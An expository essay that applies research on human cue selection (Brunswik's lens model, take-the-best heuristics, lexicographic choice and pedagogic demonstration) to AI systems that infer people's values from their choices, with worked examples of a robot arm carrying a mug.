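# What Research on Human Cue Selection Implies for AI Systems That Learn Values from People

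## Learning values from behaviour, and what counts as a cue

Value learning is artificial intelligence research on systems that infer what people want from what they do, instead of from goals that a programmer writes down. People judge and choose by attending to some features of a situation and ignoring others, and cognitive scientists have long asked which features they use. Psychologists call the available features cues, and the favouring of some over others cue selection. A system that learns from a person's choices has to infer which cues she used, often from the choices alone.

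Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by guiding it over a table, around a laptop, to where she wants the mug. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Masked IRL* that the path she traced fits several lessons. The robot could conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay near the person, do both, or move in curves. She meant only that it should avoid the laptop. If the robot instead learns to stay near her, the mistake stays hidden until someone moves the laptop, and then the arm may carry the coffee straight over the keyboard.

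A robot could draw many different lessons even from this small scene. Hwang and colleagues describe it with five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle at which the arm holds the mug. A person may want more of a feature, want less of it, or not care. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which she cares about nothing. A human picked those five features. The robot receives 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of things, with no label to show which of them matter.

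### From behaviour to a reward function

The robot has to recover a reward function, a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is. "Avoid the laptop" becomes a reward that rises with the distance between mug and laptop, and "stay near the person" becomes one that falls with the distance between mug and person. The robot scores a path by adding up the rewards of the states along it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is aimed at scoring well on it.

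The most familiar data for this are demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is behaviour, such as the guided path, from which the learner infers what to do or what matters. A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two options, such as two recorded paths shown on a screen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set. For a comparison, the set is the two options shown. For a demonstration, nobody lists the options, so the learner must assume that the person chose from all the paths she could have traced.

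People also slip, so the learner needs a model of how imperfectly they choose. The standard one is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice: a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For an option c from a set C, under a reward function r, the formula is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β sets how closely her choices follow the reward. Suppose one path is worth 2 and another is worth 1. At β = 0 she picks at random. At β = 1 she picks the better path 73% of the time, and at β = 3 she does so 95% of the time. As β grows without limit she never errs, and each choice becomes a hard constraint: whatever she chose must score at least as high as everything she passed over.

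The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies its initial belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the mug case, this can leave the robot's beliefs unchanged. Suppose the only alternative is the straight path over the laptop, and each of the three candidate lessons (avoid the laptop, stay near the person, move in curves) assigns a reward of 1 to the curved path and 0 to the straight one. With β = 1, all three give the observed path a probability of 0.73, so rescaling returns each belief to its starting value.

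Suppose the set also includes a path that curves around the far side of the laptop, away from the person. Under "avoid the laptop" and "move in curves", this path also scores 1, so probability is spread over two good paths and the observed one gets only 0.42. Under "stay near the person", the new path scores 0 and the observed one gets 0.58. A robot that began with a third of its belief on each lesson ends with 41% on "stay near the person" and 30% on each of the others. Its arithmetic is correct, but it has moved towards a wrong lesson because of its guess about which paths she was choosing between. The far side may have been out of her reach. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that nobody observes the set of options behind a demonstration, so the learner may get the set wrong and therefore the reward too.

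Comparisons avoid that trouble because both options are visible, but they carry little information. Hwang and colleagues note that each comparison yields at most one bit about what the person wants, and that systems which learn from comparisons often need thousands of them. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid where a robot must get past a rug to reach a goal. If the person compares two paths that both end at the goal, her choice can show that she wants the robot off the rug, but not that she cares about the goal. One demonstration on the same grid rules out more, because she could also have traced paths that never reach the goal.

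### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists modelled the human half of this problem decades before anyone taught robots this way. Egon Brunswik, who worked on perception, drew it as a lens, developing an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the modern version. A person wants to know something she cannot observe directly, called the criterion, such as tomorrow's temperature or how ill a patient is. She has a set of cues, each of which indicates the criterion imperfectly. One side of the lens shows how strongly each cue relates to the criterion (its ecological validity), and the other shows how strongly it relates to her judgement (her reliance on it, or cue utilisation). Her achievement is how closely her judgement matches the criterion.

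Kenneth Hammond applied the model in a 1955 study in which ten clinical psychologists each judged the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, so he could correlate the cues with the true scores, the cues with each clinician's judgements, and the judgements with the true scores. The median achievement, which is the last of these correlations, was 0.47. The correlations between cues and judgements are the most relevant to value learning. Hammond used them to infer what each clinician went by from only the cases and the judgements, which is close to what an inverse reinforcement learner tries to do. His task was much easier, because he knew the four cues in advance and had 78 judgements from each person, while the robot with the mug has only one path to learn from.

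In the lens model, how much people rely on a cue can differ from how valid the cue is. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, use the example of guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. Some of these are poor guides to age, but people may rely on them anyway. Still, reliance tends to follow validity when people get feedback. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, report an experiment in which participants chose one of three shapes and earned its area minus its price. For 306 of them, one shape was already selected. The experimenters varied how often this default was the best option from person to person, without telling participants. They then examined twelve rounds, mixed in among the others, in which the default was no more likely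 than the other shapes to be best. The more often the default had been the best option in earlier rounds, the more often people chose it in these rounds too. They had learned a cue from experience and kept using it in rounds where it didn't help.

Cues also correlate with one another, which is the part of the lens model most relevant to the mug. If two cues rise and fall together, we cannot tell from the judgements which of them the judge relied on. Brunswik complained that laboratory experiments "tied" variables together in ways that nature seldom does. Holleman and colleagues cite his example of rats that always found food behind a black door and never behind a white one. A single guided path also ties variables together, because along it the mug is both clear of the laptop and close to the person. Another demonstration with the laptop somewhere else would separate these two cues, but no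 number of demonstrations with the laptop in the same place would.

Kaufmann and colleagues add a complication in a footnote. A single number for reliance on a cue makes sense if the judge adds up her cues. If she combines them another way, it may be difficult or impossible to say how much any one cue counted.

### Three quantities that share the name "validity"

The word "validity" has caused a good deal of confusion here, because researchers use it for three different numbers.

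*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) defines the validity of a cue for choices between two options. A cue differs on a pair when one option has the feature and the other lacks it. The cue's validity is the share of those pairs in which it points to the right option. If a cue differs on 40 of 100 pairs and points to the right option in 32 of those 40, its validity is 32/40 = 0.80. Its discrimination rate is the share of all pairs on which it differs, here 40/100 = 0.40.

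A cue needs both to be of much use. Gigerenzer and Goldstein worked with the 83 German cities that had more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which of two cities was larger. Having a team in the top football league had a validity of 0.87 and a discrimination rate of 0.30. Being the national capital had a perfect validity of 1.00, but 83 cities make 3,403 pairs and the capital is in only 82 of them, a discrimination rate of 0.02. Mistry, Lee and Newell (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Models for How People Learn Cue Search Orders*, give a formula that combines the two figures into a success rate. It assumes that a person follows the cue where it differs and guesses where it doesn't:

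success rate = d · v + ½ · (1 − d),

with v for validity and d for discrimination rate. The cue with 0.80 and 0.40 comes out at 0.62. The football team scores 0.61 and the capital 0.51, barely better than tossing a coin.

In research on how people sort things into categories, "cue validity" has another meaning. Eleanor Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* defines it as the probability that something belongs to a category, given that it has a feature. In Corter and Gluck's *Explaining Basic Categories* (1992), for example, the validity of wings as a cue for birds is the probability that a thing is a bird, given that it has wings. This is easy to confuse with the reverse, the probability that a bird has wings. Corter and Gluck's newspaper figures, which they made up for another purpose, show how much the two can differ. A third of all papers are tabloids, 90% of tabloids have a picture on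 the cover, and so do 60% of papers overall. The probability of a picture given a tabloid is then 0.90, but the probability of a tabloid given a picture is 0.33 × 0.90 / 0.60, or about 0.50. A robot can confuse the two probabilities when it learns from behaviour. Someone who wants to keep her laptop dry will very probably steer around it, but a path around the laptop is much weaker evidence that the laptop is what she cares about.

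Brunswik's ecological validity is the correlation between a cue and the criterion. In some later work, it is the cue's weight in a regression that predicts the criterion from all the cues together. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also use "ecological validity" for their share of correct pairs.

These are not three scales for the same thing. Imagine five cities with sizes 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, where only the largest and the third-largest have an airport. The airport cue differs in six of the ten pairs and points to the larger city in five, so the share of correct pairs is 0.83. Call the top two cities "big". One of the two cities with an airport is big, so the probability of the category given the feature is 0.50. The correlation between airport and size is 0.58. Their zero points differ as well:

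| Quantity | Airport cue | A useless cue would score |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct among pairs on which the cue differs | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "big" given an airport | 0.50 | 0.40, the share of cities that are big |
| Correlation with size | 0.58 | 0 |

So a "validity of 0.50" can describe a worthless cue, a slightly helpful one or a rather good one, depending on how validity is measured. From here on, cue validity means the share of correct pairs, the measure that best fits comparisons.

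Computing a cue's ecological validity requires the right answers, which is a problem when the subject is values. A census supplies them for German cities, and Hammond had IQ scores. There is no such record of what a person wants, and the reward function that would supply one is what the learner is trying to find. If a cue differs in 40 pairs of options and the person chooses the option it favours in 32 of them, the learner can again compute 0.80, but this 0.80 measures how well the cue agrees with her choices. It belongs on the other side of Brunswik's lens, with her reliance on the cue. Her choices alone do not establish whether the cue also tracks what is good by her own standards.

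### Used, intended and learned cues

The lens model has one judge, but value learning involves both a person and a machine, and the person may want the machine to learn something in particular. There are therefore three sets of cues to distinguish: the used cues, which the person bases her decisions on; the intended cues, which she means to convey; and the learned cues, which the machine ends up relying on.

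In the mug example, any two of the used, intended and learned cues can differ. In the simplest failure, she steers by the laptop and wants the robot to avoid it, but the robot learns to use closeness to the person instead. The used and intended cues match, and the learned cue is wrong. She might also want the robot to avoid the laptop but steer along the edge of the table, because the edge is easy to follow and happens to clear the laptop. The used cue then differs from the intended one. A robot that recovers her steering perfectly will learn to follow the edge, and will spill coffee on the laptop if someone moves it there. A robot that learns to avoid the laptop has learned what she wants but is wrong about how she steered. If she steers by the edge and wants the robot to avoid the laptop, but it learns to move in curves, all three cues differ.

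The learner should recover the used cues if its job is to predict what she will do next, and the intended cues if its job is to do what she wants. The distinction also matters in the experiment by Forsgren and colleagues, where participants wanted points and some came to use the default as a guide to points. A learner that saw only their choices could easily conclude that they like whatever the screen has pre-selected.

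Most psychological research on cue selection, from Hammond's studies of clinicians onwards, measures which cues people use. It can directly help an AI system learn people's values only where people use the cues they mean to use, and how often they do so is an empirical question.

Researchers have proposed different ways for a learner to interpret people's behaviour. Some hold that people decide by a few good cues, so the learner should look for a short ordered list of features. One such rule, take-the-best, checks cues in order of validity and decides by the first one on which the options differ. Others argue that a person who knows the robot is watching chooses her demonstrations to inform it, so the robot should infer why she showed it this path when an easier one was available. More cautious researchers think a learner should assume little about the person, since a wrong model of how she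 chooses can lead it to infer the wrong values from good data. Some roboticists, including Hwang and colleagues, would have people say which features matter, so that a person who guides the robot along a path also tells it about the laptop.

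## The view that people decide by a few good cues

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Daniel Goldstein and Peter Todd argue that people often decide by very few cues and do well that way. They built on the work of Herbert Simon, who held that people with limited time and knowledge look for options that are good enough, and that judging a way of deciding requires looking at the environment where people use it. Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of scissors. Gigerenzer's group calls a rule ecologically rational to the degree that it suits its environment. By this standard, a good rule gives right answers there quickly and from little information, whether or not it obeys the textbook laws of rational choice.

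If a person decides by two or three cues, a system that learns her values has fewer explanations of her behaviour to choose between. But it will misinterpret her choices if it assumes that she weighs every cue and trades them off against each other.

### Take-the-best, tallying and trees

The group's best-known rule is take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe it for someone who has to say from memory which of two cities is larger. If she has heard of only one of them, she picks that one, since people tend to hear about large cities. If she has heard of both, she follows the three rules that Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, set out:

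1. Search: go through the cues in order of validity, highest first.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the cities differ.
3. Decide: pick the city that this cue favours.

If the cities don't differ on any cue, she guesses. Suppose neither city is the national capital or has hosted an exposition, but only one has a football team in the top league. She picks the city with the team. The other may have a university, a stop on the Intercity rail line and a state government, but she never checks those cues. Her decision is non-compensatory, which means no combination of lower-ranked cues can outweigh a higher-ranked one.

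A person using the rule needs to know the order of the cues but not their exact validities. Todd and Dieckmann point out that even finding the order takes considerable computation, which makes the rule somewhat less simple. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assume only that she has her own ranking of the cues, which may be wrong.

A person who uses tallying considers all the cues but ignores their order. She counts the cues that favour each city and picks the city with the higher count. In the example above, she would pick the city without the team, by three cues to one.

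A fast-and-frugal tree is a rule of the same family for sorting cases into classes. The user asks one question at a time and may reach a decision after any answer. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a tree that the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed for emergency medicine. A doctor uses it to decide whether a heart attack patient is at high or low risk. If his systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, he is at high risk, and the doctor asks nothing more. Otherwise she looks at his age, and a patient under 62.5 is at low risk. She checks an older patient for sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, and he is at high risk if he has it and at low risk if he doesn't. A young patient with low blood pressure and a normal pulse is still at high risk, because no later cue can outweigh the first. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report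 that this tree classified patients more accurately than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. Using such a tree takes almost no computation, though building one can take a lot.

People who decide this way can give an honest account of how they decide that looks false. Teachers and physicians sometimes claim to use about seven criteria, while experiments find that they often used only one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that the claim and the finding can both be right. A person who uses take-the-best may have seven cues in her list but decide by only one each time, though not always the same one. An AI system that learns from ten of her choices may therefore detect only the cues at the top of her list.

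### How accurate the rules are

To test take-the-best, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about the 83 large German cities. The simulated people recognised between none and all of the cities, and knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about those they recognised. There were 504 combinations of these two levels, with 500 simulated people for each, and each person answered all 3,403 questions about which of two cities is larger. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers first asked 26 University of Chicago students which cities they had heard of. The cities the students recognised were larger than those they didn't in about 80% of comparisons, and the simulation used that figure.

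Colleagues in statistics and economics suggested rival methods that all combined every cue. Averaged over all states of knowledge, take-the-best answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. Tallying got 65.6%, tallying with each cue weighted by its validity got 65.8%, and multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit the data, got 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information for each pair, compared with 20 for the other methods.

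The rule tied on accuracy and took much less effort. Two further rivals, which subtracted the cues against a city from those for it, scored 62%, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein traced the whole gap to how these methods handled cities that a person didn't recognise. The order of the cues also mattered less than the rule's name suggests. A version that checked cues in random order and stopped at the first that differed between the two cities scored 64.7%, about one point lower, though the gap grew to about four points for people who knew everything about the cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed that people use the rule and tested only how well it performs.

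It also set no questions about new cases. Regression got its weights from the same cities that appeared in the quiz, so nobody could see how well the methods would carry over to others. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) dealt with this by running a similar contest on twenty datasets, fitting each method to one half of the data and testing it on the other half. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, from cues such as pupils' writing scores. Ten of the datasets came from a textbook on regression, which hardly favours simple rules. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

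| Method | Cues used, of 7.7 available | Correct when fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Random cue order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases used to fit it but ranked third on new ones. Its accuracy fell by nine points, while that of each simpler method fell by four. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experienced decision theorists who heard talks about this work had guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten points worse than regression.

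Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) used the German cities again to compare take-the-best with stronger methods than regression: a neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they had learned from more. Henry Brighton then showed that Chater's team had tested the methods partly on the same cities they had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best came out ahead at every sample size, and he found the same pattern in most of the twenty datasets.

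These results all come from small tables with a few yes-or-no cues that a person had already chosen. They make it quite plausible that people could decide well enough with two or three cues. I would not expect the results to carry over to a learner that has a hundred thousand comparisons and no list of cues.

### Why ignoring information can help

A method that learns from a sample can go wrong in two ways. Its typical answer may be off because the method is too rigid to capture the true pattern, and statisticians call this error bias. Or its answers may swing about from one sample to the next because the method also fits accidents of the sample, and this is variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the standard breakdown:

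total error = bias² + variance + noise.

They illustrate it with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days and then used each curve to predict the other days. More flexible curves fitted the 30 days better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, made the best predictions. Beyond that, predictions got worse as the fit improved. In a second demonstration, they invented a place where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 still predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter can match the true pattern.

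Take-the-best works like the simpler curve. Its user ignores how the cues depend on one another, so she has fewer quantities to estimate and fewer chances of error. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this explanation by comparing take-the-best with a more thorough version of the rule. After each cue, this version recomputes the validity of the remaining cues, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. It fits known data better than plain take-the-best, but it predicted worse on new German cities.

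Three kinds of environment favour take-the-best. In the first, the weights of the cues fall steeply. If the best weighted sum gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. The first cue that differs between two options then always determines which has the higher sum, so take-the-best gives the same answers as the full calculation. In the second, the cues mostly agree, so the others add little to the best one. In the third, observations are few or noisy, so careful estimates of the weights mostly reflect noise.

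Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon worked out a more exact condition for cues that are independent of one another once the right answer is given. It uses the log-odds of each cue's validity v, ln(v/(1 − v)). Take-the-best is the best possible rule if each cue's log-odds exceed the sum of the log-odds of all the cues ranked below it. Validities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75 meet this condition, because 2.94 is more than 1.39 + 1.10, and 1.39 is more than 1.10. Three cues with a validity of 0.95 each fail it, because any two of them together outweigh the third.

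The German cities also fail this condition, since having hosted an exposition has log-odds of 2.31 and the seven cues below it add up to 6.65. Take-the-best did well there anyway, probably because each of the lower cues differs on only a quarter to a half of all pairs, so few pairs have enough of them to outweigh a higher one. Take-the-best can also lose when the condition holds. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with independent cues and steeply falling weights, where take-the-best has no bias, and the more thorough version still did better because it had lower variance.

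### How a standard learner misreads such a person

Suppose the owner of the robot arm compares pairs of recorded paths. She cares about three features, in this order: (A) the path stays clear of the laptop, (B) it stays away from her face, and (C) it stays low over the table. Each path either has a feature or lacks it. She picks the path that has the first feature on which the two differ, except that 5% of the time she slips and picks the other one.

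The robot assumes noisily rational choice. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features a path has, and expects her to pick one path over another with a probability that depends on the difference between their totals. Suppose it first sees only pairs that differ in a single feature. When only A differs, she picks the path that has it 95% of the time. With β set to 1, the weight that produces this figure is

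ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

She also follows B 95% of the time when only B differs, and does the same with C. The robot therefore gives all three features a weight of 2.94, which contains no information about how she ranks them.

The robot then has to predict her choice between a path that stays clear of the laptop but is neither low nor away from her face, (1,0,0), and a path that crosses the laptop but is low and away from her face, (0,1,1). It scores the first at 2.94 and the second at 5.89. It predicts that she will pick the first path 5% of the time, but she picks it 95% of the time. If the robot acts on its estimate, it will carry the coffee over the laptop.

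Three yes-or-no features make eight possible paths and 28 pairs, so we can check how the robot does on all of them:

| How the two paths differ | Pairs | She follows her highest differing feature | Robot expects her to |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one feature | 12 | 95% | 95% |
| In two features that favour the same path | 6 | 95% | 99.7% |
| In two features that favour different paths | 6 | 95% | 50% |
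| In all three, all favouring the same path | 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| In all three, with A and one other against the third | 2 | 95% | 95% |
| In all three, with A against B and C | 1 | 95% | 5% |

The robot is right on half of the pairs and overconfident on another seven. On six it can only guess, and on one it predicts the opposite of her preference. Seeing more single-feature pairs doesn't correct these mistakes, because it only makes the robot more confident that the three weights are equal.

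A weighted sum can represent her ranking. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the path (1,0,0) scores 4 and (0,1,1) scores 3, and she prefers the path with the higher total in all 28 pairs. The robot wrongly treats the consistency of her choices as a measure of how much she values each feature. She chooses just as consistently when two paths differ only in C as when they differ only in A. This consistency shows that she knows which path she prefers, but pairs that differ in one feature contain no information about how much of C she would give up for A.

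The robot in effect treats her slip rate as the validity of her cues. Its calculation would suit a problem in which A, B and C were independent signs of some fact, each right 95% of the time. Two of them should then outweigh the third, as Katsikopoulos and Martignon's condition implies.

Showing the robot pairs in which the features conflict helps only partly. If it sees all 28 pairs equally often, with unlimited repeats, the best-fitting weights for A, B and C are about 4.1, 2.2 and 1.1. The order is now right, and the robot predicts that the person will prefer (1,0,0) to (0,1,1), but with a probability of 69% when the truth is 95%. For pairs that differ only in C, it predicts 75%. It can't do better because it assumes noisily rational choice, in which slips become rarer as the gap in value grows. If weights of 4, 2 and 1 gave 95% on a gap of 1, they would imply that she slips about once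 in 130,000 choices on pairs that differ only in A, where the gap is 4, but she actually slips once in twenty. A learner that assumed an ordered list of features and a constant slip rate would fit her choices exactly.

Such a learner would also have fewer possibilities to search. The mug scene has five features, and a person may want more or less of each. That allows 6,330 ordered lists, of which only 90 contain one or two features. A comparison gives at most one bit, so even without slips a learner needs at least 13 comparisons to identify one list among all of them, and at least seven if it can assume the list has only one or two features. By assuming this, the learner is again betting on low variance, this time in its model of the person. The assumption helps only if people really choose this way, which experiments have to test.

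Lower-ranked cues are hard to learn even when the assumption is right. Of the 28 pairs, A settles 16, B settles eight and C settles four. In the 16 pairs that A settles, her choices depend only on A, so a learner that has seen only those pairs has learned nothing about B and C. It would be a mistake to conclude that she doesn't care about her face.

### Values have no census

All the accuracy results above, like cue validity itself, depend on a known right answer, but no external record provides one for what a person wants. If someone prefers a quiet flat to a large one, there is no right answer against which to measure the validity of quietness, so take-the-best has no order in which to search the cues. This is the most serious conceptual objection to extending the rule from judgements of fact to values.

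Its defenders can answer that cues don't have to be ranked by validity. In *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009) accept that a preference has no objective outside criterion, and conclude that a researcher has to infer both the order of the cues and the person's decision rule from her own choices. Ranking cues by their importance to the person gives lexicographic choice, in which she compares options on the cue that matters most to her and considers the next one only if they tie. The stopping and decision rules stay the same.

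One example is a woman who ranks six holidays. She puts Spain by plane first and Spain by car second, then France by plane, Italy by plane, France by car and Italy by car. Three cues, applied in order, produce this ranking: whether the holiday is in Spain, whether she flies, and whether the holiday is in France. Each later cue only breaks ties left by the earlier ones. Sorting by country first or by transport first would not give the same ranking.

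Dieckmann and colleagues used an algorithm that finds such lists from people's rankings or ratings. Fourteen aspects can be ordered in about 87 billion ways, too many to try one by one. The algorithm has to check at most 16,384 sets of aspects, because how many pairs of options a new aspect puts in the wrong order depends on which aspects came before it, not on their sequence. It can therefore build the best long list from the best short ones. In their study of ski jackets, an additive model predicted people's preferences better than such lists did on average, though not for everyone.

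Adding up points would also produce her ranking of the holidays. If Spain gets 4 points, flying 2 and France 1, the six holidays score 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in her order. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether she added up points or went down a list. With the right points, a sum could predict her choices equally well, but a learner has to estimate the points from limited data, so its predictions may be worse. Dieckmann and colleagues cite simulations in which additive models predicted the choices of strictly lexicographic choosers less well than lexicographic models did, even though suitable weights existed.

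Amos Tversky proposed two further rules of this kind, both of which can describe choices that have no right answer. In elimination by aspects (1972), a person with many options picks an aspect she wants, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other aspects until one option is left. His other rule, the lexicographic semiorder, is for cues that come in degrees. She decides by the first criterion only if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise moves on to the next. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, generalised this rule and worked out which patterns of observable choices are consistent with it. Researchers can therefore test it without an outside standard for what the person ought to choose.

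Semiorders are awkward for a value learner because they can produce preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose the robot's owner prefers the path that stays further from the laptop if the distances differ by more than 5 centimetres, and otherwise the shorter path. Path P passes 20 centimetres from the laptop and is 90 centimetres long. Path Q passes at 16 centimetres and is 80 long, and path R passes at 12 and is 70 long. She prefers Q to P and R to Q, because the distances in each pair differ by only 4 centimetres and the shorter path wins. But she prefers P to R, because P is 8 centimetres further from the laptop. A reward function gives each path one number, and no three numbers can satisfy all three preferences. The weights 4, 2 and 1 worked earlier only because the robot's features were yes-or-no.

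So there are workable models of people choosing by a few cues when there is no correct answer. But this reply no longer supports the claim that choosing this way is good for them. Tversky wrote that elimination by aspects "cannot be defended as a rational procedure of choice". Gigerenzer and Brighton answer such criticism with accuracy tests, which is a strong answer for cities and schools. Preferences can't be scored for accuracy, so the twenty datasets don't answer Tversky's criticism.

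Another defence of the view is that people refuse to trade some things. Adding up cues requires a common currency, and Todd and Gigerenzer argue that some things, such as love, true friendship and military honours, have no price. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the example of someone in deep financial trouble who has two ways out, one of which involves killing a person. She takes the other, however else the two differ, and no sum of money would change that. They say hierarchies of moral values are often non-compensatory in this way. They offer examples but no measurements, and write only that such things are "supposed to be" without a price, so how far people's actual choices fit the claim remains open. If it holds even for a few values, the worked example becomes more worrying, because a learner with equal weights would let many small conveniences outweigh those values.

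A single choice can also involve both facts and values. When the robot's owner steers around her laptop, the chance that each path will cause a spill is a matter of fact, and so is the validity of distance from the laptop as a cue to that chance. How much delay she would accept to keep the laptop dry is up to her. She may use take-the-best to judge the risk of a spill and weigh the delay carefully, or do the opposite. A learner that finds a stable order in her choices must still work out whether the order reflects what she values or only how she predicts what will happen.

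## The view that people choose demonstrations to inform the learner

So far the robot has interpreted its owner's choices as if she made them only for her own ends. But a person who guides a robot arm over a table usually knows that it will learn from her, and she may choose a path for what it teaches. The cognitive scientists Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modeled this idea mathematically in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. In their model, a teacher picks the example that most raises the learner's belief in the right hypothesis, and the learner draws conclusions knowing this.

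A robot can therefore interpret the same path in two ways. In a literal reading, the person did the task as well as she could. In a pedagogic reading, she chose the path to teach the robot, so the paths she could have shown but didn't are also informative. Roboticists often call a robot that reads people pedagogically "pragmatic", a term from the study of language.

### Examples that rule out other explanations

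*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" by giving three examples. She could give 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both sets are correct, and random draws from the even numbers, with replacement, are equally likely to produce either. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably think the concept is "the number 2", because that concept produces 2, 2, 2 every time, while random draws from the even numbers up to 1,000 produce it once in 125 million tries. The examples 2, 18, 202 rule out "the number 2".

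Shafto and colleagues describe the teacher and the learner with one formula each:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Here d is the set of examples, h is a hypothesis, and P(h) is how strongly the learner believed h beforehand. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors informative examples. At α = 0, she picks at random among sets of correct examples. At α = 1, she picks each set with probability proportional to how strongly the learner would then believe h. As α grows without limit, she comes to always pick the set that would produce the strongest belief in h.

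Each formula contains the other, so we have to solve them together. One method starts with a learner who assumes the examples were picked at random. We work out what a teacher would show this learner, then what a learner would infer from that teacher, and repeat until the answers stop changing. The formulas can have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one we reach. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

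They tested the model with a game in which a teacher marks points on a board to show where a rectangle lies. All points inside the rectangle are equally good members of the concept, but two points in opposite corners reveal much more about its location than two points near the middle. Eighteen students played the teacher. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points they chose lay in the corners, and 97% of the outside points lay close to the rectangle's edge.

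Other students guessed the rectangle from the points. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew a rectangle with the points in its corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not. When one point was inside and one outside, only the students who had already played the teacher tended to put the inside point in a corner.

In another experiment, 28 students saw 27 lines, most of them close to the average length, and chose three to teach someone else how the lengths varied. Random draws would mostly give three medium lines. Nearly half of the students chose a short, a medium and a long line. The teaching model fits this result much better than random choice does, but more than half of the students chose other combinations.

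### Doing a task and showing it

Ho and colleagues applied the same reasoning to inverse reinforcement learning. They start with a person who is only doing the task. Under a reward function R, she takes action a in state s with probability

P_doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. This is noisily rational choice applied one step at a time, with 1/λ in the place of β. The product of the probabilities of her steps is the probability of her whole path j. An observer who reads her literally applies Bayes' rule:

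P_observing(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) · P(R) / Σ P_doing(j | R′) · P(R′).

A person who is showing the task chooses her path by what this observer would conclude:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α.

The last sum runs over all the paths she could show.

Ho and colleagues use an example on a grid three squares wide and two high. The person starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the possible goals, X and Y, are in the two top corners. She can reach X by an outer path, left and then up, or by an inner path, up and then left. The first step of the inner path would also make sense if she were heading for Y. Suppose that someone heading for X takes each of these paths with probability 0.45, while someone heading for Y mistakenly takes the outer path to X with probability 0.02 and the inner one with probability 0.08. Suppose also that the observer initially considers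 the two goals equally likely.

| Path | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | How often a teacher of X takes it (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer path to X | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 77% |
| Inner path to X | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 23% |
| Inner path to Y | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | almost never |
| Outer path to Y | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | almost never |

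A person who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either path. A teacher prefers the outer one because people who want Y are less likely to take it, so it gives the learner better evidence that the goal is X.

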